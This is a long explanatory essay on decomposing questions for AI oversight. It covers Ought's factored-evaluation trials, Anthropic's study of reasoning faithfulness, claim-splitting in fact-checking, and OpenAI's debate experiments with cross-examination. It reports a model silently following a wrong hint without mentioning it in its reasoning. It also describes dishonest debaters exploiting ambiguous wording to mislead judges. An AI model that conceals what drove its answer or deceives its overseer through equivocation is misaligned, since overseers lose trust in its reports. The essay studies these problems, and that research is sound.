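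Saunders and colleagues hoped to move on to deeper trees and longer texts, up to whole collections of books. But Ought had already ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, according to its October 2020 post presenting Elicit, then a tool for forecasters. In June 2019, Stuhlmüller had hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for a limited set of questions. Evans announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). In a comment on that post, Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had become of the planned experiments. In August 2022, Ought said that its findings had "seemed brittle" and had depended heavily on the choice of task. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method didn't work or the task had been a poor test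 of it.

### Where the judges went wrong

Saunders and colleagues also examined each mistake made when using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They counted nine false claims that the procedure accepted (false positives) and 12 true claims that it rejected (false negatives), though the precision and accuracy they report for this setting imply eight false positives. A tree could have more than one cause of error.

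| Type of error | Cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (9 trees) | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| | Individual steps were too complex | 8 |
| | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |
| False negative (12 trees) | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | It was unclear whether the root claim was true | 5 |
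| | The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| | A claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| | A subclaim was too specific | 3 |

Missing evidence and complex steps occurred together in seven of the nine false positives. In one, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political view of Chinese history and its criticism of Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Although the subclaims together seem to support the root claim, none of them linked the excitement to politics, and the judges didn't notice this.

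Those judges had to decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, which seems like one of the easier things to check without context. They had the conclusion and all the premises, so they did not strictly need more of the review to see that something was missing, but they did need someone to point out the gap. The second expert could not do so, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and no sentence in the review states what the subclaims left out. Saunders and colleagues proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, supported by quotations. A philosopher who objects that an argument conflates two kinds of wrong would need the same freedom. In other trees, the quotations misled the judges because they meant something different in the full review.

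Six of the true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread out. One review described a film about a woman called Ruth and the people she puts up with, such as a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence is strong evidence that the reviewer likes it, so an expert who can use only a few short quotations has little to choose from. Saunders and colleagues expected larger trees to help with such cases.

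Ought also proposed larger trees as a remedy for complex steps, since an expert can divide a hard step into several easier ones. Under the weakest-link rule, though, every added step is another chance to reject a sound argument. If judges accept each sound step four times out of five, independently, a tree of four sound steps passes 41% of the time and a tree of ten only 11%. Smaller steps would therefore have to be considerably easier to judge for larger trees to help. Ought did not test this or any of its other proposed remedies.

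Some of the errors may not have been the judges' fault. On a second look, Saunders and colleagues doubted whether three of the nine "false" claims were false and whether five of the 12 "true" ones were true, even though an expert who had read the entire review had been at least 90% sure in each case. Their remedy was to have several people check each root claim before anyone built a tree on it, which works for a film review because the checkers can all consult the same text.

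## What is gained and lost when each part is handled without its context?

In one of the Ebert trees, an expert had to defend the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert quoted the review calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and saying the film turns into one about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant adults in their twenties who behave like children. Readers of the whole review can work this out from other details, for example that one of the group is a college graduate. A judge who sees only the two quotations will probably picture teenagers.

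Ought found this pattern in many of its trees and described it with two probabilities. If S is the false claim, q a short quotation and t the full review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A careful reader who has seen only the quotation should think the claim more than 60% likely. After also reading the review, they should think it less than 10% likely.

A rebuttal was supposed to close this gap, but often no 200-character quotation could. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant remarks were scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters. Moving from 60% to 10% means shifting the odds from 3 to 2 in favour of the claim to 9 to 1 against it, a factor of 13.5. If the review contains four separate hints about the activists' age, and each halves the odds, a judge who starts at 60% ends up at about 9% after reading all four but is still at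 43% after reading only one.

True claims had the opposite problem when the evidence was spread over many sentences, as in the paragraph about Ruth. Ought also imagined a reviewer who spends two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that. An expert with a larger tree could present the scenes one at a time, but somebody would still have to judge their combined effect, and would need most of the two paragraphs to do so.

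More text would have helped in all these cases except that of the film banned in China, because no sentence in the review contains the missing information.

### Keeping a hint away from the person answering

Missing context can also be an advantage, because context can sway a judge. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured this with an early Claude model in *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*. They compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In the first kind of decomposition, it breaks the question into subquestions and answers them in one text. In the second, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, inserting its earlier answers into any later subquestions that depend on them, until it has enough to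 answer the original question.

One of the questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model asked two self-contained subquestions about when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

The researchers tested whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model relies on what it has written, the mistake should often change the answer. In another test, the user added a remark suggesting a wrong answer. The model often adopted the suggestion, but the researchers never saw this mentioned in its reasoning.

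| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Fresh context for each subquestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Fresh contexts reduced the effect of the suggestion because the suggestion came with the original question. The copy of the model that is asked when The Shins formed doesn't receive the suggestion, so its answer can't be biased by it. The suggestion is still in context when the model writes the subquestions and combines the answers, which may explain the remaining 9.2 points. Splitting the question within one context made the model more suggestible than plain chain of thought did, so the protection came from withholding the context, not from the question-and-answer format. But the format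 accounts for most of the improvement on the inserted mistakes, where fresh contexts added only about five points.

The benefit did not extend to every kind of bias. None of the three methods lost more than three points when the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". Fresh contexts also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions nobody could answer without more context, got no useful reply, and repeated them. A wrong part also does more harm to a method that relies more on its parts. These results come from one model that is now very old, but the reason a fresh context blocks a hint does not depend on the model.

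### Repairs that gave the context back

Ought's researchers ran into the problem of missing context while building Elicit, which by then answered questions about scientific papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a simple two-step method. One program picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant to a question, and a language model answered from that paragraph alone. They tested this method on papers for which they knew the right answers, looked for the step that had failed, changed that step and tried again.

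They did this for three tasks. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial (only 20 papers), from 53% to 70% at reporting how well participants had kept to their treatment (135 answers), and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing papers (100 questions).

Most of the original failures came from missing context. In the second task, the model wrongly replied 51 times that the paper did not mention the matter. Each time, the answer was outside the paragraph the model had received, so the reply was correct for that paragraph. The program also missed the placebo in 14 trials, each time because it had picked a paragraph without the clearest statement that the trial used one.

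In all three tasks, the fix included showing the model more of the paper, usually several paragraphs in their original order. On the language-processing questions, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding examples of good answers raised it to 69%. The examples are also context, because they show what the person asking wants to know. Without examples, the model reported that patients in a nursing-home study had "good compliance", but after seeing some it added that the patients had taken in about 400 kilocalories a day from the supplement.

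But adding text did not work well. When Reppert and colleagues put the paper into the prompt, the model described only 30% of the placebos correctly, against 65% for the final split version. They also tried adding background from earlier paragraphs in square brackets, to make each paragraph self-contained. They report that this improved results on some tasks, but the original program they compared it with was also worse at selecting paragraphs. With the same selection method, the brackets raised accuracy from 55% to 65% at identifying a paper's experiments, but lowered it from 78% to 75% at identifying the treatment groups and from 61% to 54% on adherence to treatment. The information on adherence was mostly self-contained already, so the brackets added noise.

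One of the splits in *Iterated Decomposition* closely followed how a person would reason. The model listed the groups in a trial, described each, and checked whether any had received a placebo. The researchers looked at the records and found that these steps had contributed almost nothing. Nearly all of the improvement at detecting placebos, from 71% to 98%, came from asking the same simple question of every paragraph. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%.

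### Checking a text claim by claim

Researchers have tested splitting most thoroughly in fact-checking. To check a long chatbot answer, many systems break it into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, then search for evidence on each claim and combine the verdicts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual reason for splitting, that one false detail is easy to miss when everything around it is correct. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) supports this. When the system did not split a statement with several parts, the checker tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them.

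Still, splitting often fails to help. In *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4 did almost equally well with and without it, but splitting was two to four times as expensive. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that the effect depends on how good the checker is. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's success rates on true and on false claims, so guessing scores 50%. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest of their three ways of splitting raised a weak checker from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. Splitting helps a weak checker because small claims are easier for it, but a strong checker can already handle the original claim, so it gains little and still has to judge any claims that were damaged by the splitting.

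Hu and colleagues examined cases that the checker got right before splitting and wrong afterwards. Some of the smaller claims had lost a detail or had a "they" that no longer referred to anyone. Others repeated each other or contained something the original did not. The splitter also dropped the relations between facts, which would matter a great deal in philosophy, where arguments depend on words like "because", "unless" and "only if". For example, "The factory closed because the council raised its rent" splits into "The factory closed" and "The council raised the factory's rent". Both can be true when the original is false, and checking them does not test whether the rent increase caused the closure.

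Some of this damage can be repaired. When a model looked for such errors and rewrote the claims, balanced accuracy on chatbot answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for the finest split. But the same checker had scored 65.3% without splitting, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy that splitting had lost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that checkers did not do best on the smallest claims, and proposes training a program to decide how far to split.

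Each part also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims. People marked the passages in news articles that were relevant to each subclaim and labelled the subclaim true, false or unverified. A language model then judged each rumour as a whole. The paper reports the model's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

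| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all the evidence, without splitting | 0.56 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own passages | 0.63 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own passages | 0.55 |

Splitting clearly helped only in the third case, where the model had been told which subclaims were true. The score of 0.63 therefore shows how useful splitting could be if somebody had already judged every part correctly. Without the labels, the model did slightly worse with the selected passages than with the unsplit rumour and all the evidence. The annotators had selected only the minimum needed to justify each label, and the model may have needed some of what they left out, much as the Ebert judges did. When the model used its own labels and was given all the evidence again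 for each subclaim, the score fell to 0.43. On a second collection of claims, splitting without labels or separate evidence lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. Akhter and colleagues conclude that finding the right evidence for each part is a bigger obstacle than splitting.

### Making a claim stand alone

The wording of a part must include enough context for someone to find evidence for it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which the host favors free markets and the guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. A program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations." A reader would probably say that this claim makes sense by itself. But a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false, although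 the original sentence was true.

Since people can't reliably tell beforehand which context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson proposed a test. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the short version left out something important. The verdicts can also agree for different reasons. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" may be judged true because a John Miller designs buildings, even though the text was about Stephen Miller, who was described as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

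They used the test on four programs, including their own, Claimify. Claimify puts context that it has inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a checker can see which words were not in the sentence. It extracts no claims from a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning even in context. With evidence from Google, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, against about 78% for the other programs. The missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% of its claims. For another 7.9%, the verdict was the same, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. In 5.8% of cases the short version did better, because the full version was too specific for the search to find supporting evidence.

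A subquestion can also carry too much context. "Why did the minister lie about the budget?" assumes that the minister lied, and a worker who receives only that question has no chance to object. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) reports better fact-checking when a model writes subquestions that assume nothing, although nobody checked by hand that the questions met this standard. Such assumptions are hard to avoid in philosophy. For example, "When does the wrong befall the father?" assumes that there is a wrong.

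### The same problem, alone and in company

The content of a hint or a loaded question can affect a judge, but irrelevant text also changes how recent models reason. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The models saw each problem alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, or together with a second problem to solve. They solved between 73% and 83% of the problems when each was presented alone. Their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 10 percentage points after the Shakespeare extract, and by 10 to 20 points when they were given a second problem to solve.

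The models also wrote up to 74% less reasoning on the same problem when it came with other material. In one of the models that Rodionov and colleagues examined closely, the reasoning before the first candidate answer became 12% shorter and the reasoning after it 36% shorter, so the model mainly cut back on checking. The researchers then took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and let the model continue. It stopped within 64 tokens in 21% of cases when given only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first.

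The model also reported more confidence when irrelevant text was present. The researchers took reasoning it had written when given only the problem and had it rate its confidence in that reasoning. It gave the highest rating 62% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 90% of the time when Shakespeare's text came first. Asking for maximum effort did not stop the model from shortening its reasoning. Training one model on examples with irrelevant text restored the length of its reasoning, but the text still lowered its accuracy.

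Less checking does not always reduce accuracy much. The 74% reduction comes from a model answering science questions, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. Accuracy also fell little on easy mathematics problems, and most of the loss was on the medium and hard ones. These results favour giving a model one part at a time, particularly if the part is difficult. But the extra text in these tests had nothing to do with the problem, so the results don't show that a judge should do without the rest of an argument. A model that reads a debate before judging one of its steps might check less carefully and still judge better, because it knows what the step means.

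### How far models can split their own work

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) had models decide how value-added tax applies to a transaction and varied how finely the decision was divided. The undivided version produced 49 wrong decisions, and in 30 of them the earliest mistake was about which country's rules applied. Two intermediate splits produced 34 wrong decisions each, and one of them had no mistakes about the country. The finest split produced 46 wrong decisions. In 39 of those, the first mistake came in the last step, where one worker combined the other workers' results.

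A recursive language model decides how to split a long text. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the text stays outside the prompt, and the model writes small programs to look at parts of it and call other models on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini used this way beat the larger GPT-5 used normally on difficult long-text tests, and at lower cost. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with two other models. One level of splitting helped a great deal on complex tasks but hurt on simple look-ups. A second level made results much worse, because the models made unnecessary calls and did not keep to the required format. The top-level model has an advantage over a participant in Mosaic because it can go back to the text when an answer makes no sense.

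In theory, very deep splitting should be possible. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model that can hold S tokens in view at a time can solve problems that need a number of steps exponential in S, if it may call itself on subproblems. As with the workers who pass short messages, the proof does not show that a real model would find the right way to split a problem. In such systems, according to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the caller receives only the answer to a subproblem, not the working. The answer is enough when the subproblem is to find the year a band formed. In the orchard tree, the caller would receive a bare "yes" about the slandered man, without the reason needed to tell whether that answer also applies to the dead.

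The longest successful split is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). A model that is right 99% of the time would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps, so the system takes several votes on each step and stops when one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

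1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of four votes (k = 4), the chance of a wrong result is about one in 100 million at each step, or 1% over the whole million-step task. Even with p = 0.9, a lead of eight votes gives a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

By the same formula, voting makes things worse when most judges miss the relevant context. If only 40% of judges would realise that "kids" might mean adults, and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the right answer wins only 16% of the time. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but judges who all lack the same piece of context tend to make the same mistake. *LEAD* (2026) reports a related limit on a puzzle with jumping checkers. Even with 32 votes per step, the system was limited by how reliably the model could carry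 out a single move.

### A premise and what the other side has conceded

In a dispute about the orchard, the daughter's defender might say, "Her father will never find out that she sold it." Nobody would deny this, but a judge has to decide whether it supports the conclusion that selling does not wrong him, and that depends on what the two sides have already agreed. The premise nearly settles the matter if they have agreed that breaking a promise wrongs someone only by disappointing him, but it gives the conclusion almost no support if they have agreed that the slandered man was wronged although he never heard of the slander.

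A judge who sees only the premise and the conclusion has to guess which of these applies. Ten such judges might split six to four, and the split would reflect their guesses about the background, not the quality of the step. Cooper and colleagues' view that arguments are easier to judge in context applies well here. But a judge who reads the entire dispute also learns which side seems to be winning, who writes better and perhaps what a famous philosopher thinks. The wrong suggestions in Radhakrishnan's experiment show how much such things can matter.

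A better question for the judge would include the concession and leave out the rest: "Suppose that something can be bad for a person who never finds out about it. A father will never find out that his daughter broke her promise to him. Is that a reason to think she does not wrong him?" This applies Claimify's bracketed context to an argument. It adds one sentence, and the judge doesn't need to know who is arguing or who made the concession.

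Whoever chooses that sentence can be as selective as the experts who picked quotations from Ebert. Perhaps the other side granted only that something can be bad for a *living* person who never finds out. The father is dead, so the word "living" might restore some force to the defender's premise, but a judge whose version omitted it would not know that. Comparing verdicts with and without the full history, as Metropolitansky and Larson do for facts, would catch some of these omissions. A changed verdict in fact-checking shows that the missing words mattered to the evidence, but in philosophy it could equally mean that the history swayed the judge. An experimenter could partly separate these explanations by adding an irrelevant remark, such as a stranger's opinion of the conclusion. If the verdict changes with the word "living" but not with the stranger's opinion, the judge is probably responding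 to the argument.

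## What happens when a subquestion can be read in more than one way?

Leaving out the word "living" deprives a judge of context that somebody could have supplied. Ambiguity is harder to fix, because a judge can have every word of a claim and still not know what the person making it means. That person may also prefer to put off choosing a meaning until they know which one will help them. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when they had people debate physics problems in front of a judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how they tried to prevent it.

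### Debates about melting ice

In each debate, two people who understood a problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One was honest and defended the correct answer. The other defended an answer that was clearly worse. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

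The team wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It had originally planned to collect many verdicts and compare them with those of people who had read nothing or only a single explanation. But a small improvement over these groups would not have shown that honesty has a systematic advantage, and the 90% target was quicker to test. If a procedure just met the target, judges would get three or more of ten debates wrong only about 7% of the time, so a few failures are enough to reject a bad procedure.

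In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The workers hurried, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. These judges did not reliably find the right answer either.

The dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of an argument. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest side avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and both sides repeated their most persuasive points. Barnes told Filan that closer reading would not have been enough. Someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell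 which accusation to pursue, though the physicists may know.

### Zooming in on one claim

The team therefore had the debaters choose one small claim at a time. In each round, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of up to 250 characters, with a main claim and two to four supporting claims. Each then had another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round. When no challenged objection remained, or the debate reached a fixed depth, the judge decided the final round, and its winner won the debate. The team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so the procedure had to work under unfavourable conditions.

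These rules stopped debaters from changing the subject, but they made ambiguity worse. It is hard to define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, and each new round moves a claim further from the sentences that showed what it meant. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making a claim with two readings, one that is true but doesn't support the conclusion and one that supports the conclusion but is false. If the opponent challenges the claim, the debater defends the true reading. If the opponent accepts the claim and challenges the inference, the debater switches to the false one. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because an honest debater with so little space will also write ambiguous sentences.

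Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend the false claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10. The first count is correct, but the second is correct only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in this range? | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
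|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice |
| 5 is excluded | No, only 7 | Yes |

Neither meaning makes the whole argument work, but the debater can include 5 in a round about the second count and exclude it in a round about the addition.

An opponent can easily spot a simple shift in a word's meaning and ask which meaning applies. The shift was harder to expose in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But the water spills over only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increases. That stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water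 and air weighs almost nothing. The honest debater had to explain this in 250 characters to someone who found the physics confusing, and such explanations did not reliably work. "Displacement" and "weight" also had more than one reasonable meaning each.

### Questioning a saved copy

The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier version of the opponent. It works like this when the debaters are computer models:

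1. Whenever a debater writes a claim, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent finds that the claim has two readings and asks the copy about it in at most 200 characters, for example "Does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?"
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It doesn't know how the debate went on, so it can't tell which reading would now be convenient.
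4. The opponent can repeat the question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy, and quote an answer to the judge.
5. The opponent uses the answer to decide which part of the argument to challenge.

If the copies consistently say 5 is excluded, the opponent challenges the claim that there are two primes in the range. If they consistently say it is included, the opponent challenges the addition. A debater who wants to keep both readings has to answer unpredictably, and then the copies contradict one another. If each copy picks a reading by tossing a coin, the chance that ten copies agree is about 0.2%. The debater's only other option is to evade the question. The team hoped the opponent could then rephrase it and show the judge the evasive replies. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true also can't rely on that claim later.

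Barnes told Filan that her first idea was to have debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because nobody can list the answers to all the questions an opponent might ask. A saved copy of a debater achieves nearly the same thing, since it fixes the answers without anyone writing them out.

Repeated questions could also hurt an honest debater. If one copy in twenty misunderstands the question, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong, and the rules let the opponent choose which answer to quote. A judge who treats any contradiction as proof of dishonesty will sometimes punish an honest debater for a misunderstanding.

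People can't be copied, so the team designed two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the round in which the claim first appeared and replay the debate from there with the answer fixed. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. In the other, each side has a second member who leaves the room. When a debater suspects the opponent of shifting meanings, the opponent's partner returns, reads the debate only up to the claim in question, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then guesses which answer came from the partner who had not seen the rest, and a correct guess wins the debate. The team had not tested this version. One commenter pointed out that a debater who expects to lose should always try it, because a random guess wins half the time.

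Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice. They give a few worked debates as evidence but don't compare how often judges were right with and without cross-examination.

### What cross-examination adds in theory

Irving and colleagues proved that debate without cross-examination can decide the problems in the class PSPACE. In theory, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which theorists believe is larger. NEXP contains problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, although the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

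Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory at any one step is too large for the judge to read. Bob wants to ask for the state at the halfway point and challenge whichever half contains the mistake. But Alice can describe that state only vaguely, and her description may fit an enormous number of exact states. Some of these states agree with the first half of the computation and others with the second, so the ambiguity prevents Bob from telling which half to challenge.

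Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice, taken from the start of the debate, about any single bit of memory at any step. Her most likely answers to all those questions form a complete history of the computation, although nobody writes it down. Since the result is wrong, this history must contain a faulty step. Bob finds it by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate, so he needs about 40 rounds to search a trillion steps. The judge then checks that one step, which involves only a few bits. If Alice changes one of those bits at the last moment, Bob quotes what her earlier copies said about it.

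This proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob can predict what Alice would answer. Barnes and colleagues justified the second assumption by making the debaters copies of each other. A commenter objected that each copy may put its effort into studying its own side. One of the researchers replied that the two could share their internal calculations as well as their training. Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, so they may face arguments too large for either to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to reduce this problem.

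Theorists still use the idea. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) has one debater carry out the judge's computation while the other points to a single alleged error. The paper proves that the number of queries a judge needs grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

The 2019 team was less sure how models would behave when trained under these rules. A dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, and all of them are the same model. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners lose unless they make the same move. Any rule that helps partners match also lets the other pair predict their move. The team therefore thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives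 a different protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Its proof treats the judge as a black box that returns verdicts on claims, which seems to assume that each claim has one meaning.

### Choosing the better answer

Some claims are hard to judge even when everyone understands every word. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes the sentence false or neither true nor false. A judge who has to mark it true or false must first take a side in that dispute.

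They avoided the problem by having the judge decide which of two answers is better. If the question is "Is the King of France bald?", the judge can tell without a theory of truth that "France has no king" is a better answer than either "yes" or "no".

This also lets a debater reject a loaded subquestion such as "When does the wrong befall the father?" by offering the rival answer "It never does, because nobody is left to wrong." But if both debaters accept that the father was wronged and disagree only about when, the judge will choose a time and the assumption will go unchallenged.

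### Questions that needed a definer

Some of the physics problems were ambiguous. The team wanted questions with one clearly right answer for anyone who understood them, and several seemed suitable at first. The team noticed that there was a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer only when somebody had to construct a dishonest argument. People who already know the intended answer tend to read a question in the way that leads to it, so somebody with a reason to look for another reading is more likely to find one.

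The team later added a question-definer, a person the debaters could ask what the problem meant. The definer knew no more physics than the judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer, but could read other problems from the same book to learn what simplifications its author usually made. This is sensible for textbook problems, because if a problem doesn't mention friction, the definer can check the rest of the book to see whether to ignore it.

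Philosophical questions rarely come with someone who can say which reading was intended. One of the researchers, replying to a comment on the write-up, was fairly comfortable with defining a debater's question by how its writer would have clarified it at the time, but was less sure about the question at the top of the debate, particularly whether its meaning could include things the person asking did not yet know. Someone who asks whether the dead can be harmed has usually not decided whether harm has to be felt, and might not need to ask if they had.

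### A consistent debater with the wrong meaning

Cross-examination catches a debater who uses a word in two ways, but not one who uses it consistently in a sense that misses the point of the question. Determinism, for example, is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In a debate about whether free will is compatible with determinism, a debater might define a free action as one where the person would have acted differently if they had chosen to. Every saved copy of the debater would repeat this definition, but it makes the answer an easy "yes", because determinism allows that a different choice would have led to a different action. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave this example in 1998, in a passage that Ball quotes in *Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?* Jackson complained that such definitions turn interesting debates into "easy exercises in deductions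 from stipulative definitions".

If one debater relies on a particular reading of "free", the opponent will object that people don't mean that by the word, and the debate will turn to what the word means. The same can happen with "knows" and "harm". Whoever judges such a debate has to decide whether the meaning matters.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposes a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that the two sides disagree about a sentence only because they disagree about what some word in it means. The standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once the two sides distinguish these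 meanings, they no longer disagree.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. If two people disagree about whether a man is a murderer, they can usually restate the dispute without that word, for example as a disagreement about whether he used the knife. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may agree about its size and orbit and disagree only about the word. When the parties define the word differently, they give each definition its own label. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants and another defines it as being the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask which one moral responsibility requires. If they disagree about that, they have found a clearer version of their dispute. If they agree about that and everything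 else that freedom₁ and freedom₂ involve, Chalmers thinks the original dispute was verbal. The same goes for a dispute about whether we know many things or almost nothing, if the parties only set different standards for "know".

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it and on what they already agree about. If a worker receives only the question "Is free will compatible with determinism?", neither the worker nor the person who sent it can tell whether the dispute is verbal.

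Agreement can also be merely verbal. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (Belleri, 2021) compares two official definitions of torture. The United Nations counted severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. In 2002, the US Department of Justice required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting impairment of a significant body function. Both could report that "the prisoner was tortured" if a prisoner suffered organ failure under interrogation, but they would contradict each other if the suffering were severe and fell short of the department's threshold. If two workers in a decomposition tree use these different definitions, a vote will count their "yes" answers about the first prisoner as agreement, although they would disagree about a prisoner who suffered less extreme pain.

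### When a definition answers the question

Sometimes people need to know what a word means, as in Chalmers's examples of laws, contracts and promises. If the daughter promised never to "sell" the orchard, she may reasonably ask whether a 99-year lease would break her promise. The answer depends largely on what she and her father understood by "sell" when she made the promise. Cross-examination suits this case well because it fixes a meaning at the time of speaking, before anyone knows which meaning will be convenient.

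For other questions, a definition may be irrelevant. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an ordinary concept with an improved one is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". According to *The Old Problem Problem*, no reply to this objection has yet been fully satisfactory. Herman Cappelen has argued that two people can discuss the same topic even if they use a word with somewhat different meanings. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, finds that Cappelen's argument answers the objection when the objection rests on ordinary judgments about whether people are talking about the same thing, but does not answer every form of it.

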